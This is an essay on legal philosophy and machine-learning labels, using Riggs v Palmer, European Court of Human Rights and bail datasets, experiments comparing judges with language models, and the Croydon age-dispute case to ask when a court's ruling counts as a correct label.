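Inclusive positivists think Raz's account is too narrow. They hold that the law of a particular place can include moral standards, provided its officials have a practice of treating those standards as law. The view is still positivist because whether that practice exists is a social fact, even if what the standards require may be a moral question. Suppose New York's judges had a settled practice of refusing to enforce claims founded on a serious wrong, and morality determines what counts as a serious wrong. Then Elmer's label depended on a moral truth before anyone ruled, and the Court of Appeals could have got the label wrong by making a moral mistake.

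Kenneth Himma argued in *Final Authority to Bind with Moral Mistakes* (2005) that this does not describe legal systems like that of the United States. Suppose the law makes a statute valid only if it meets some moral standard, and a final court decides whether it does. If the court makes a moral mistake, other officials still treat its decision as binding, and they would have treated the opposite decision as binding too. Himma concludes that the test officials really use is what the court decides morality requires, and that what morality in fact requires seems to play no part in it.

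The natural reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to a court that misread a date in a statute as well as to one that misjudged morality. As with Hart's scorer, a duty to comply with a final ruling does not make the ruling correct in either case.

Himma's argument is stronger on what happens after the ruling. Once the Court of Appeals had ruled, New York's courts treated "killers may not inherit" as law, and they would have done so even if the court had been wrong about the morality. An inclusive positivist can accept this by saying that the ruling added a new source of law. But then morality bears on the correct label mainly before a final court rules, and Himma has shown that this period matters less to officials than inclusive positivists tend to suggest.

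### Dworkin: a right answer before the ruling

Ronald Dworkin made *Riggs* famous among philosophers in discussions that began in 1967. He used it to argue that positivists had left legal principles out of their account of law. The principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong was not in the wills statute, but Earl treated it as law that bound him rather than as an outside reason for changing the law.

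Under Dworkin's interpretivism, a judge looks for the set of principles that best fits and justifies past legal practice as a whole. Gray's reading fits the words of the statute very well, but Earl's fits the statute together with the rules on fraud, undue influence and insurance, and gives a more attractive account of their purpose. If Earl's interpretation is better overall, the correct label was "not entitled" all along, even in 1887, when the lower court held the opposite. The state's highest court recognised and enforced that label in 1889, and would have been wrong if Gray had won two more votes.

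Dworkin thought that nearly every legal dispute has a right answer of this kind. One argument for this is that the state should not use force against Elmer if his aunts' case is only as good as his. Litigants must therefore be assuming that one side has the better case, and the right answer is a ruling for that side. Coleman and Leiter point out that legal reasons can support exactly one outcome even if no lawyer could have predicted it. But they also think the state may enforce a ruling that good legal reasons support, even if the opposite ruling had equal support.

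Dworkin also argued from the way judges write. Earl and Gray disagreed about what the law already was, and neither said that it left the case unsettled. Coleman finds this unpersuasive, because people can talk for a long time as though there were facts of some kind when there are none. Dworkin could fairly answer that saying judges are mistaken or pretending whenever they argue about a hard case is a serious claim that needs evidence.

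Meyer points out that neither Earl's opinion in *Riggs* nor most later commentary mentions the unusually light sentence the trial court gave Elmer. The usual penalty was life in prison, but he went to the new Elmira Reformatory, which paroled him in 1886 and discharged him the next year. Meyer suggests that the majority found it intolerable for him to get the farm as well, and chose its principles to justify denying it to him. He compares the opinion to a counterfeit coin that had to pass only once. In a similar case in 1896, the court relied instead on its powers in equity, an approach Meyer thinks was legally sound.

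This evidence about motive is circumstantial, and Meyer presents his account as a hypothesis that he can test only as far as the surviving records allow. Even if it is true, it does not show that Earl was wrong, because a judge can reach the correct label for a bad reason. But it weakens the argument from how judges write. If Earl did not believe that existing law disqualified Elmer, his writing that it did is poor evidence that there was existing law on the point.

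Meyer also holds that reasoning unsound in 1889 became valid later as the law around it developed. An interpretivist can partly agree, because principles have to fit past practice, which keeps growing. In 1939, in *In re the Estate of Sparks*, the New York judge Delehanty wrote that the legislature had no need to disqualify killers because the maxims already did. By 2001 the Court of Appeals, in an opinion by Judge Ciparick, was deciding whether "the doctrine of Riggs v Palmer" also applied to the killer's own heirs. A classifier that labelled a New York murderer "not entitled" in 2001 was correct on almost any theory of law, but the theories disagree about whether the same label would have been correct in 1888.

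### Moore: a right answer that judges might never find

On Michael Moore's view, judges' opinions matter even less. He holds that legal facts are independent of what anyone believes about them, and that they often depend on moral facts, which are also independent of belief. If it is really wrong for a killer to inherit, that helps make it true that Elmer is not entitled to the inheritance, even if every judge in the country thinks he is.

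The view is easiest to accept for words like "gold" and "death". When chemists learned more about metals, they found that some of what people had called gold was not gold. It is more natural to say that the earlier speakers were wrong than that the word changed its meaning and the metal stopped being gold. Moore treats legal language the same way, so courts can discover what the law's words have referred to all along. The comparison is less convincing for "entitled to inherit". An entitlement exists only because people set up a system of property, and Moore needs moral facts to determine what counts as one, as chemical structure determines what counts as gold.

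Coleman and Leiter raise a different objection, about access to legal facts. If these facts do not depend on any evidence that lawyers have, it is hard to see why judges would be good at finding them, and, if judges are not, why anyone should obey. Moore replies that judges learn legal facts much as people learn ordinary ones, by working towards a set of beliefs that are consistent and support one another. Coleman and Leiter answer that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can still be false, because nothing in the method connects it to facts that hold independently.

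Outside law, most metaphysical realists would explain knowledge by its causes. A person knows that there is a table in the room because the table causes her to see it, even if she doesn't understand how. Coleman and Leiter think this explanation doesn't work in a courtroom, where a judge has to know, and be able to state, the grounds for her ruling.

The objection weakens Moore's position less than it may seem to. It gives a reason to doubt that judges know the legal facts, but someone could share that doubt and still believe such facts exist. The objection is a serious problem, though, for anyone who wants to score a classifier. If no court or panel of experts can reliably find the correct label for Elmer, nobody can put that label in a reference standard.

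### Four grades of objectivity

The four grades on the scale of Coleman and Leiter, which runs from the taste of ice cream to physical objects, correspond closely to four ways of making labels:

- Subjective, where the individual's belief settles the matter: a dataset in which one person labels each case and nobody can overrule the label.
- Minimal, where the majority's belief settles it: a majority vote among several labellers.
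- Modest, where belief under ideal conditions settles it: in practice, the nearest equivalent is a panel of experts with the complete file and enough time to find one another's mistakes.
- Strong, where nobody's belief settles it: a label for some outside fact, such as the presence of strychnine in a bottle, which a laboratory test can reveal but does not create.

Most positivists, including Leiter, have favoured something close to minimal objectivity. Its great advantage is that judges can find out what other judges think. But its answer in *Riggs* depends on which judges count. The Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Elmer, but six of the eleven people who ruled on his claim sided with him, and Meyer's history suggests that a larger majority of American courts of the period would have done so. Anyone who takes a majority vote among labellers must also choose whom to ask.

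Minimal objectivity also makes disagreement hard to understand. Coleman and Leiter imagine a town where everyone stops at red lights but people disagree about what to do in an emergency. If the rule is only the shared practice, it requires nothing in an emergency, although everyone in town believes it requires something. Gray and Earl likewise each thought the other had misread the law, but on this view, if judges had no settled practice on the question, there was no law on it for either of them to misread.

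Another worry is that the majority's prejudices become legal facts. If most judges are wealthy white men, the law will be whatever those men take it to be. Coleman and Leiter answer that training and a sense of their role also shape judges, so nobody can predict their rulings from their backgrounds alone. They still think the worry is real, and it is one of their reasons for developing modest objectivity, which they think Dworkin is also committed to.

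Critics may suspect that modest objectivity is just minimal objectivity, because lawyers' shared practice seems to decide which conditions are ideal. Coleman and Leiter reply that the ideal conditions are part of the concept the practice uses, and that what people believe still differs from what they would believe under those conditions. They add that judges may be unable, even in principle, to know Moore's legal facts, but are only sometimes unable in practice to reach an ideal judge's conclusions. In easy cases a real judge comes close enough to the ideal to reach them.

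*Riggs* was a hard case. Earl and Gray had the same facts and legal sources, and neither made an obvious error of logic, so better information would probably not have made them agree, though freedom from bias might have. If Meyer is right that Elmer's short sentence swayed the majority, an ideal judge could well have sided with Gray. Or ideal judges might have split as the real ones did. Coleman and Leiter accept that even ideal judgement will sometimes find no legal fact. If that was true in *Riggs*, Elmer had no correct label until the court gave him one.

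They also argue against critics who say both that legal facts are subjective and that many cases have no correct answer. If a legal fact is whatever the judge believes it to be, then the judge's belief about a case creates a fact about it, and a ruling that matches the belief is correct, so no case lacks an answer. A critic who thinks the law gave no answer in *Riggs* must believe that some standard other than the judge's belief could have supplied one and failed to, and so is assuming that legal facts are objective.

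The argument works against the critics, but it covers only cases in which a judge has formed a belief. Before anyone sued, no judge had an opinion about Elmer. Once seven judges had opinions, two disagreed with the other five, and a purely subjective view does not determine whose belief counts. The same reasoning applies to datasets. If the labeller's belief is what makes a label correct, a table with a label in every row does not show that every case had a correct answer before the labeller reached it.

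On every view in the table below, the ruling gave the aunts official ownership of the farm, so the third column lists only what else the ruling changed.

| View | Was there a correct label before the ruling? | What else did the ruling change? | Could the highest court have been wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes's prediction theory | Only as a forecast of what the courts would do | It showed which forecasts were right, and changed later ones | Not about the law |
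| Hart | Yes, if judges had a settled practice on whether the maxim could defeat the statute; otherwise no | It made law if practice was unsettled | Yes, in the core; in the penumbra it could only reason badly |
| Raz | Yes, if the legal sources settled the matter without moral argument | It made law if the sources conflicted, and changed the law if they favoured Elmer | Yes, about what the sources required; otherwise only morally |
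| Inclusive positivism | Yes, if official practice made a moral standard part of the law and the standard had an answer | It added a precedent that binds even if it rests on a moral mistake | Yes, through a moral mistake, though Himma doubts that this is the test officials use |
| Dworkin | Yes, the one that followed from the best interpretation of past practice | It added to the practice that later interpretations must fit | Yes |
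| Moore | Yes, whatever anyone believed | Nothing about whether Elmer had been entitled | Yes, and so could ideal judges |

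## Court cases: rulings as the answer key, and judges scored against one

Most researchers who train classifiers on court cases use the court's ruling as the correct label, because they can't study thousands of cases closely enough to judge each ruling independently. This treats every ruling as correct by definition. A few experimenters instead write a case to which they think the law gives a definite answer, present it to real judges, and score the judges against that answer. The choice matters because a language model can give the experimenters' answer every time and still disagree with more than half of the judges.

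### Which court's ruling counts

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases by majority vote. A few cases go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision and sometimes disagree with the Chamber. A dataset that mixes rulings from both therefore takes its labels from two authorities that might decide the same case differently.

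Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tested how much this matters. They trained a language model on 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about Article 6, the right to a fair trial, to predict "violation" or "no violation" from the facts of a case. They chose the Grand Chamber as the authority on the correct label, so a Chamber case has a ruling but lacks the label they want, which is what the Grand Chamber would have decided. They call such labels indeterminate.

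"Indeterminate" here means that nobody can observe the answer. Steging and Zbiegień warn against confusing this with whether the law has an answer at all. The labels are also missing only because of the choice of authority. For a developer who wants to know what the Chamber decided, all 5,902 cases have a correct label, and the Chamber's ruling makes it correct.

They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases in training, five of which use the judges' individual votes. Suppose a Chamber finds a violation by five votes to two. The usual practice is to label the case "violation" and ignore the split. Another method enters the case seven times, with five copies labelled "violation" and two "no violation", each counting for one seventh. The case can also be entered once with the label 0.71, the share of judges who found a violation. Another method labels the case "violation" because at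 least one judge found a violation, and another labels it "no violation" because at least one judge did not. The last keeps only unanimous cases, so it drops this one.

To score the results, Steging and Zbiegień used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no labels track each other. It is 1 if they always match, −1 if they never do, and around 0 if the classifier does no better than chance. If TP and TN are the numbers of violations and non-violations that the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of non-violations it labels "violation", and FN is the number of violations it misses, then

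MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Matthews correlation is a harder test than counting matches. The Chamber found a violation in about 70% of its cases in the test set, so a program that always answered "violation" would match the rulings about 70% of the time, but its Matthews correlation would count as 0.

The model was trained on cases from before 2015 and tested on later ones, 34 from the Grand Chamber and 871 from Chambers. Each method used seven training sets with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The table gives the mean score over the seven, multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation in brackets.

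| Method | What it does with Chamber cases in training | What it assumes | Grand Chamber cases | Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels | Uses the Chamber's ruling | The Grand Chamber would have ruled the same way | −4.67 (6.10) | 14.43 (2.61) |
| Grand Chamber only | Omits them | Cases reach the Grand Chamber at random | 18.74 (19.96) | 0.14 (2.95) |
| Grand Chamber only, reweighted | Omits them, but gives more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | Every case had some chance of reaching the Grand Chamber, and the data include everything that affected it | 23.11 (17.36) | 1.23 (6.78) |
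| Nearest neighbour | Copies the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Cases with similar texts would get the same ruling | 5.49 (10.97) | 9.10 (6.60) |
| Every vote | Enters each judge's vote separately | All the judges' views are equally valid, even when they conflict | −5.86 (14.71) | 16.17 (4.35) |
| Average vote | Uses the share of judges who found a violation | The average is meaningful | 1.89 (17.31) | 14.47 (3.93) |
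| Any vote for | Labels a case "violation" if one judge found one | A judge who finds a violation is right | 1.42 (19.20) | 11.58 (5.52) |
| Any vote against | Labels a case "no violation" if one judge found none | A judge who finds no violation is right | 3.86 (16.55) | 14.37 (3.06) |
| Unanimous only | Omits cases with a split vote | Unanimous Chambers are right | 1.29 (13.40) | 15.15 (3.71) |

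When the developers kept the Chamber's labels, the model learned something about how Chambers rule but did no better than guessing on Grand Chamber cases. When they trained it on Grand Chamber cases alone, the pattern reversed. Thirty-four cases are far too few to show that the two courts apply different standards, though the results might suggest it.

The Grand Chamber found a violation in 16 of the 34 cases. A model that correctly labelled 10 of those 16 and 10 of the other 18 would score 18, while one that got 8 right in each group would score −6. The difference between keeping the labels and training on the Grand Chamber alone is therefore about four cases. A model that guessed at random would often score at least 15 points above or below zero. With a standard deviation of almost 20, the Grand Chamber method could also easily have scored below zero with a different choice of training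 cases.

The results on the 871 Chamber cases are steadier, and there the models trained only on Grand Chamber cases plainly failed. But each of their training sets had just 116 cases, against 1,376 for the Chamber sets, so they may have had too little to learn from. More than half of the Grand Chamber cases in the training data also exceeded the model's length limit, so it processed only the beginning and end of those.

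The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that Steging and Zbiegień draw. How a developer labels the cases that the chosen authority never decided can change the model's prediction for an individual case. For one Chamber case, the average predicted score for a violation was 0.93 under "any vote for" and 0.02 under "unanimous only". They looked for unusual features that might explain the range in that case and in another with an equally wide range, but found none. They do not claim that any of the nine methods is correct. Nobody can check the methods' assumptions, because the Grand Chamber never heard those cases.

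### Split votes and appeals

A five-to-two ruling binds the state as much as a unanimous one. If the label means "the Chamber found a violation", the two dissents don't affect whether it is correct. If it means "there was a violation", they are some evidence that the majority was mistaken, much as a second radiologist's disagreement is some evidence that the first misread a scan.

The judges' votes are hard to weigh as evidence, though. Entering 0.71 as the label assumes that all seven judges are equally reliable, but a careful dissent may be better reasoned than the majority's opinion. The rule that one vote for a violation is enough assumes that a lone dissenter who finds a violation is always right. No theory of law implies that, and Steging and Zbiegień acknowledge that some of their assumptions may be especially implausible in law.

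Split votes can at least show whether a classifier has trouble with the same cases as the judges. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) compared models' confidence with the votes in the same court and found only limited correspondence, so a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether the judges had split.

Appeals offer another way to compare authorities, because two courts rule on the same dispute. The dataset *AppealCase* (2025) matches first and second rulings in civil cases and records whether the second court had new information. If new evidence came up on appeal, as the DNA profile did in Peter Sullivan's case, a reversal doesn't show that the first court reasoned badly. If the second court reversed the ruling on the same facts, at least one court misjudged the case, assuming it had a correct answer. A developer who uses the later ruling as the label is trusting the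 higher court.

We also can't infer much about unappealed cases from reversal rates among appealed ones, because people mostly appeal when they think they can win, just as baseball players mostly challenge the calls they think the umpire missed. Similarly, the Grand Chamber found violations in 47% of its test cases, compared with 70% for the Chambers, but the difference could easily be because the Grand Chamber hears harder cases.

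### Forecasts and finished rulings

*Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed the work that researchers usually call "legal judgment prediction" and found that only about 7% of the papers predicted court decisions. The main difficulty is the text that the models read, because a real forecast can use only what someone could have known before the ruling.

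Steging and Zbiegień gave their model the facts as the Court recorded them after ruling, and they classify their task as outcome categorisation. A judge who has concluded that a trial was unfair has reason to describe its delays at length and to leave out what turned out not to matter. The model may use these choices to match the ruling without having learned anything that would have helped the parties before the Court ruled.

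The problem is most serious for anyone who shares Holmes's view of law as a forecast, because a system that sorts finished rulings hasn't learned to forecast new ones. For someone who thinks rulings report an independent legal fact, the selected facts make the Court's conclusion look better supported than the whole file might, so the model is less likely to detect a mistaken ruling.

### Bail: a ruling that hides the fact

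In bail cases the label concerns a fact, but the judge's decision can stop anyone from observing it. A court that grants bail releases a defendant before trial on condition that he returns. Developers have trained systems on past cases to estimate how likely a defendant is to fail to appear. Defendants kept in jail almost always appeared because they were in custody, so their records don't show whether they would have returned if released.

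*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studies 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. The records are accurate about what happened, but a judge deciding whether to release a defendant needs to know what the defendant would do if released, and the records of detained defendants don't contain that.

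They compared five ways of labelling the detained defendants:

- Keep the recorded label, "appeared".
- Label all of them "failed to appear", on the assumption that the judges who detained them were right to expect it.
- Leave them out and train only on defendants whose behaviour the court could observe.
- Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them.
- Give each of them a label based on the 52 most similar released defendants.

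The difference can be large. Suppose a court releases 60 out of 100 defendants, of whom 6 fail to appear, and detains the other 40. If a developer keeps the recorded labels, the failure rate is 6%. If she labels all the detained defendants failures, it is 46%. If she leaves them out, it is 10%, which is right for the whole group only if they would have failed to appear at the same rate as the released defendants. The true figure could be anywhere between 6% and 46%. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two extreme methods as bounds, which seems the best use for them, since neither describes the defendants believably.

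Steging and Zbiegień trained three common types of statistical model with each method. On cases with an observed outcome, the mean Matthews correlation ranged from 9.79 to 11.45 on a scale with a maximum of 100, so none of the systems predicted well. The method that treats detention as failure scored lowest for every type of model in their table, although they write that keeping the recorded labels worked worst on these cases. The scores differ by less than two points.

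The predictions varied more than the scores. Changing the labelling method altered the estimated risks more than changing the type of model did, although reweighting the released defendants made almost no difference. Two systems could therefore have nearly the same score but give quite different risk estimates for a detained defendant. The score can't show which estimate is right, because it is calculated from defendants the court released.

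Labelling everyone in jail "failed to appear" treats the judge's decision as if it settled what the defendant would have done. The decision is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because a judge may deny bail to a defendant she thinks is dangerous but fully expects to turn up. Steging and Zbiegień also count defendants who stayed in jail because they had not paid their bail. The judge had agreed to release these defendants on payment, so the label may reflect only that they had no money. People who cannot afford bail make up about a third of those in pretrial detention in the United States.

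A wrong label of this kind is very hard to correct. Sullivan could point to DNA from the crime scene, but a detained defendant can't show what he would have done if released. If judges then detain similar defendants on the system's recommendation, those defendants can't prove it wrong either, and the next dataset will contain more of the same labels.

There may not always be a definite fact for a label to match. Whether a released defendant comes to court can depend on a missed bus or a sick child. In such a case, a correct label could probably give only the chance that he will appear. But that chance would still depend on him and his circumstances, not on the judge's opinion of him.

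### A war crimes appeal without an answer key

Researchers running experiments on judges first studied what influences their rulings, and only later scored the rulings against an answer key. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge read the briefs on a tablet, which logged the documents they opened, and wrote a short summary of their reasons.

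Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the case file. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was committing war crimes. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. His appeal raised one legal question, whether aiding and abetting requires help that is "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that he had to go free if the law requires this.

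The experimenters varied the precedent the judges read and the identity of the general. Some judges read about a recent appeal decision, *Šainović*, which held that specific direction was not required. The others read about *Vasiljević*, in which the tribunal used the words "specifically directed" while explaining how aiding and abetting differs from taking part in a joint criminal enterprise. The general was either Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a political party, or Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped run a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers conveyed his deep regret.

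In Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the decisions of 31 judges were strongly associated with sympathy for the defendant and not with the precedent. Law professors had wrongly predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would. When 91 students at elite US law schools received the same file, their decisions followed the precedent rather than sympathy for the defendant.

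This doesn't show that the students got the law right and the judges got it wrong, because Spamann and Klöhn did not define a correct answer and both precedents were open to attack. The prosecution argued that the defence had taken the words in *Vasiljević* out of context. The defence argued that the court in *Šainović* had not needed to decide the point, and cited a dissenting judge who had said so. Because of these objections, a judge could reasonably have given little weight to either precedent.

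The effect of sympathy is better evidence of error, and it doesn't require an answer key, because what a general did after the war has no bearing on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. If a judge would have convicted Vuković and acquitted Horvat, at least one of those rulings would have been mistaken, provided the law had an answer. But each judge saw only one general, so the experiment cannot identify which judges would have ruled differently for the other. Only about eight of the 32 judges read each of the four versions of the file, so the experiment needs a larger sample before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

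A later, larger experiment, reported by Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, covered 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The documents judges consulted and the reasons they gave differed by country, but these differences did not follow the divide between common-law systems, which rely heavily on precedent, and civil-law systems, which rely on codes.

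In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the original appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent but not by the general's character. They tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, with little or no success. They call it a formalist judge, one who applies the legal rules strictly.

In their introduction, Posner and Saran also write that the model followed the law "more accurately than the judges did". The experiment doesn't quite support this. It shows that GPT-4o's answers changed with the precedent, but whether they should have changed depends on how much weight a disputed precedent deserves. A model that always followed the last decision it was given would have produced the same pattern. Showing that the model was more accurate would require a case whose correct answer is much less open to dispute.

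### A car accident with an answer key

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) came closer to this by asking 61 federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a dispute about a car accident. The accident had happened in one state, and both parties lived in the other. The choice affected how much the injured person could recover, because one state's law limited damages.

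The experimenters asked some of the judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule, *lex loci delicti*, that the law of the place of the accident applies. They asked the others to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which instead has a standard, under which a judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this standard to favour the parties' home state, so they had an expected answer for every version.

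The judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. As in the original appeal, the experimenters varied which party was more sympathetic, but this time they found no evidence that it mattered. The comparison had only about thirty judges on each side, so the difference between the rule and the standard is uncertain. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the abstract they published in 2022, they claimed "at best weak evidence."

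The departures have several possible explanations. In the draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. In a blog summary posted by Lutzi (2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. The setting may also have contributed, since these judges faced neither appeals nor public criticism.

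In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same problem to newer language models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Posner described this work in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges sometimes made factual as well as legal errors, while the models made none.

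GPT-5's perfect score here means that it agreed with the experimenters in every case. If a developer scored the same answers against the judges' rulings, GPT-5 would agree with about 77% of the rulings in Wyoming and fewer than half in South Dakota, where it would do worse than chance at choosing between two states. The developer would report that GPT-5 is a poor classifier, while the experimenters report that it is a flawless one.

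### Mistakes and lawful judgement

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the expected answer as an error. But they note that a standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using that discretion lawfully. This argument is much less plausible for a rule, and the two states need separate treatment.

Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and nobody disputed where that was. For Hart this is a core case, and for Raz the legal sources settle it without moral argument. On both views, a judge who applied the other state's law made a mistake. Dworkin would allow her to argue that a deeper principle, such as full compensation for injured people, justified a different result. But a state adopts a fixed rule largely so that judges don't reopen that question in every case, and an interpretation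 that ignored this purpose would fit past practice badly. Moore could say that an unjust rule doesn't determine what the parties are really entitled to, but he would need a moral argument that the experiment doesn't provide.

On Holmes's theory, by contrast, if about three judges in four follow the rule, a client in Wyoming should expect it to decide his case but know that it may not. The judges who didn't follow the rule made no mistake about the law, on this theory. But the laboratory is a poor guide even to how real courts will rule, because a real judge knows that a higher court may reverse her, and the client can appeal.

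Discretion might excuse the judges under South Dakota's standard. If the state's courts have regularly chosen the parties' shared home, Hart would say that practice has made the answer fairly settled, and a judge who rejects it is probably wrong. If they haven't, the case may fall in the penumbra, where a judge can reason badly but can't misstate the law. Raz would say much the same about questions the legal sources leave open. In such a case, the experimenters' answer is one of several reasonable choices, and giving it every time shows only that a model is consistent.

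Dworkin would say that the standard has a right answer even if lawyers disagree about it. On his view, the experimenters have offered one interpretation and the judges who departed from it have offered another, and we decide between them by comparing their reasons. Moore would add that both interpretations might be mistaken. On either view, GPT-5's perfect score shows that it got the law right only if the experimenters read South Dakota law correctly.

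The judges' tendency to rely on the place of the accident makes the appeal to discretion less convincing. Under a standard, a judge uses discretion by weighing each state's connections to the dispute. A judge who simply applied the old rule didn't weigh anything, so she didn't use her discretion. Another judge might have weighed all the connections and concluded that the place of the accident was the most significant. Their rulings would look identical in a dataset, and a reader could tell them apart only if the judges gave their real reasons.

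The sympathy effect in the war crimes appeal is harder to defend under any theory in which judges should justify their decisions. Even where Hart thinks the law does not settle a case, a judge should choose for reasons she can defend, and a defendant's later political career is not a reason to read a criminal statute differently. Dworkin requires judges to apply the same principle to Vuković and Horvat. The judges were deciding guilt rather than a sentence, which a judge might reasonably reduce for remorse.

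Posner is more sympathetic to the judges. In the lecture he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This defends the judges only if their departures from the law show experience and wisdom. The experiments recorded what influenced the judges but did not separately measure whether their decisions were better. An experienced judge may depart from a rule because she has learned when it works badly, or out of a habit that nobody has corrected.

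*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judges in ways that respect the value of human judgement. That may well be right, but these scores don't support it. Posner gave a better reason at the end of the lecture, when he said that in cases where the arguments are evenly balanced, he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". If the legal reasons really are equal, no answer key could show that the judge's choice was correct and the model's was wrong. The judge's ruling settles the official label because she holds the office, and people can ask her to answer for it.

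## Age disputes in asylum: a fact the authority can get wrong

A young person who reaches Britain alone and without papers may say he is 15 while an immigration officer thinks he is 20. Neither can prove it, and sometimes the young person doesn't know his own age. But he was born on a particular day, so he either is or isn't under 18. The English statute on housing children who have nobody to care for them combines this question with a more open one, whether a child is "in need". In 2009 the country's highest court had to rule on who makes the final decision on each question.

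### The *Croydon* case

Two young asylum seekers, known as A and M, brought the cases that the UK Supreme Court decided in *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009). A arrived from Afghanistan in November 2007 and gave a birth date that made him fifteen and a half. Two Croydon social workers interviewed him and concluded that he was an adult. His solicitors then produced an Afghan birth certificate with the date he had given, and a paediatrician put his age between fifteen and seventeen.

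M said he was nearly 17 when he arrived in November 2006. Social workers in Lambeth, another London borough, thought he was over 18 and, after a review, over 20. An immigration judge, who did not know of their assessment, accepted a paediatrician's opinion that he was 17, and the Home Secretary gave him leave to remain. The immigration authorities therefore treated M as a child, while Lambeth, which he had asked for housing, treated him as an adult.

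Section 20 of the Children Act 1989 requires a local authority to house "any child in need" in its area who "appears to them to require accommodation" for one of three reasons, such as having been abandoned. Section 105 defines a child as a person under 18. The boroughs argued that a court could overturn an age assessment only if it was unfair or irrational, and two lower courts agreed. A and M argued that the court had to decide their ages for itself.

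All five Supreme Court judges ruled for A and M. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, pointed out that Parliament had applied the words "appears to them" to the need for accommodation but not to being a child. The duty in the 1948 law covered a child "appearing to them to be under the age of seventeen". Parliament left those words out in 1989, and courts normally presume that such changes are deliberate.

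The two wordings create different labels, much as "convicted of murder" differs from "has committed murder". Under the 1948 wording, the local authority had no duty to a 16-year-old boy it thought looked 20, because the duty depended on its impression of his age. Under the 1989 wording, the authority must house him if he meets the other conditions, and an official who turns him away as an adult has made a mistake.

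Lady Hale also relied on the rest of the Act, where "child" has the same definition. One section lets a local authority lock up a child in its care for up to 72 hours without a court's permission. If it locked up an adult by mistake, he could go to court at once, and the judge would have to find out whether he was a child. The authority's reasonable belief that he was a child would be no defence.

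The boroughs answered that "child in need" is a single expression, so whoever decides need should also decide age. Lady Hale thought the Act separated the two. To decide whether a child is in need, social workers must consider what standard of health or development is reasonable for that child, how likely he is to reach it, and which services might help. She wrote that, within the limits of fairness and rationality, such questions have "no clear cut right or wrong answers". But she thought the question of whether someone is a child does have "a right or a wrong answer", though it may be difficult to find.

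### Who may overrule whom

A court can set aside social workers' decision that a child is not in need if they acted unfairly or if no reasonable authority could have reached it, but the court cannot replace their judgement with its own. If they decide that a young person is an adult and he disputes it, the court weighs the evidence itself and decides whether he is more likely to be a child or an adult. Lord Hope, who agreed with Lady Hale, added that the local authority has no margin of discretion on age. Social workers still make the first assessment, and a court has to decide the person's age only if someone challenges it.

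Even when a question has a right answer, the statute determines who decides it, and that could be someone other than a court, even someone who is bad at deciding. Lady Hale discussed an earlier homelessness law that required a council to house people if it was "satisfied" that they qualified. That wording left the facts to the council, although anyone who decides facts can get them wrong.

The court can be wrong about age too. Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes and rightly thinks in each that the young person is 60% likely to be under 18. She should find all 100 to be children, and about 40 of those findings will be false. The law accepts this because each case must be decided, and finding them all to be adults would be wrong more often.

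A local authority's verdict on need comes much closer to making the label correct, but doesn't guarantee it. Social workers who ignored a serious illness could reach a decision that no reasonable authority would reach. Parliament has also defined a disabled child as in need, whatever the social workers think. Between those limits, Hart would probably treat need as a matter on which officials can reason badly without misstating the law. Dworkin might hold that there is a best answer even there. *Croydon* is consistent with that view, because a court can defer to social workers without believing their answers are always best.

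The evaluative question of whether A and M were in need hardly mattered. Lord Hope found it very hard to see how an unaccompanied child seeking asylum could not be in need, so the case was mostly a dispute about their ages.

### Refugee status before recognition

The United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) takes a similar view of refugee status itself. Its *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), which guides the officials who decide asylum claims, states in paragraph 28 that a person is a refugee as soon as he meets the definition in the 1951 Refugee Convention. This necessarily happens before anyone formally determines his status, so he "is recognized because he is a refugee".

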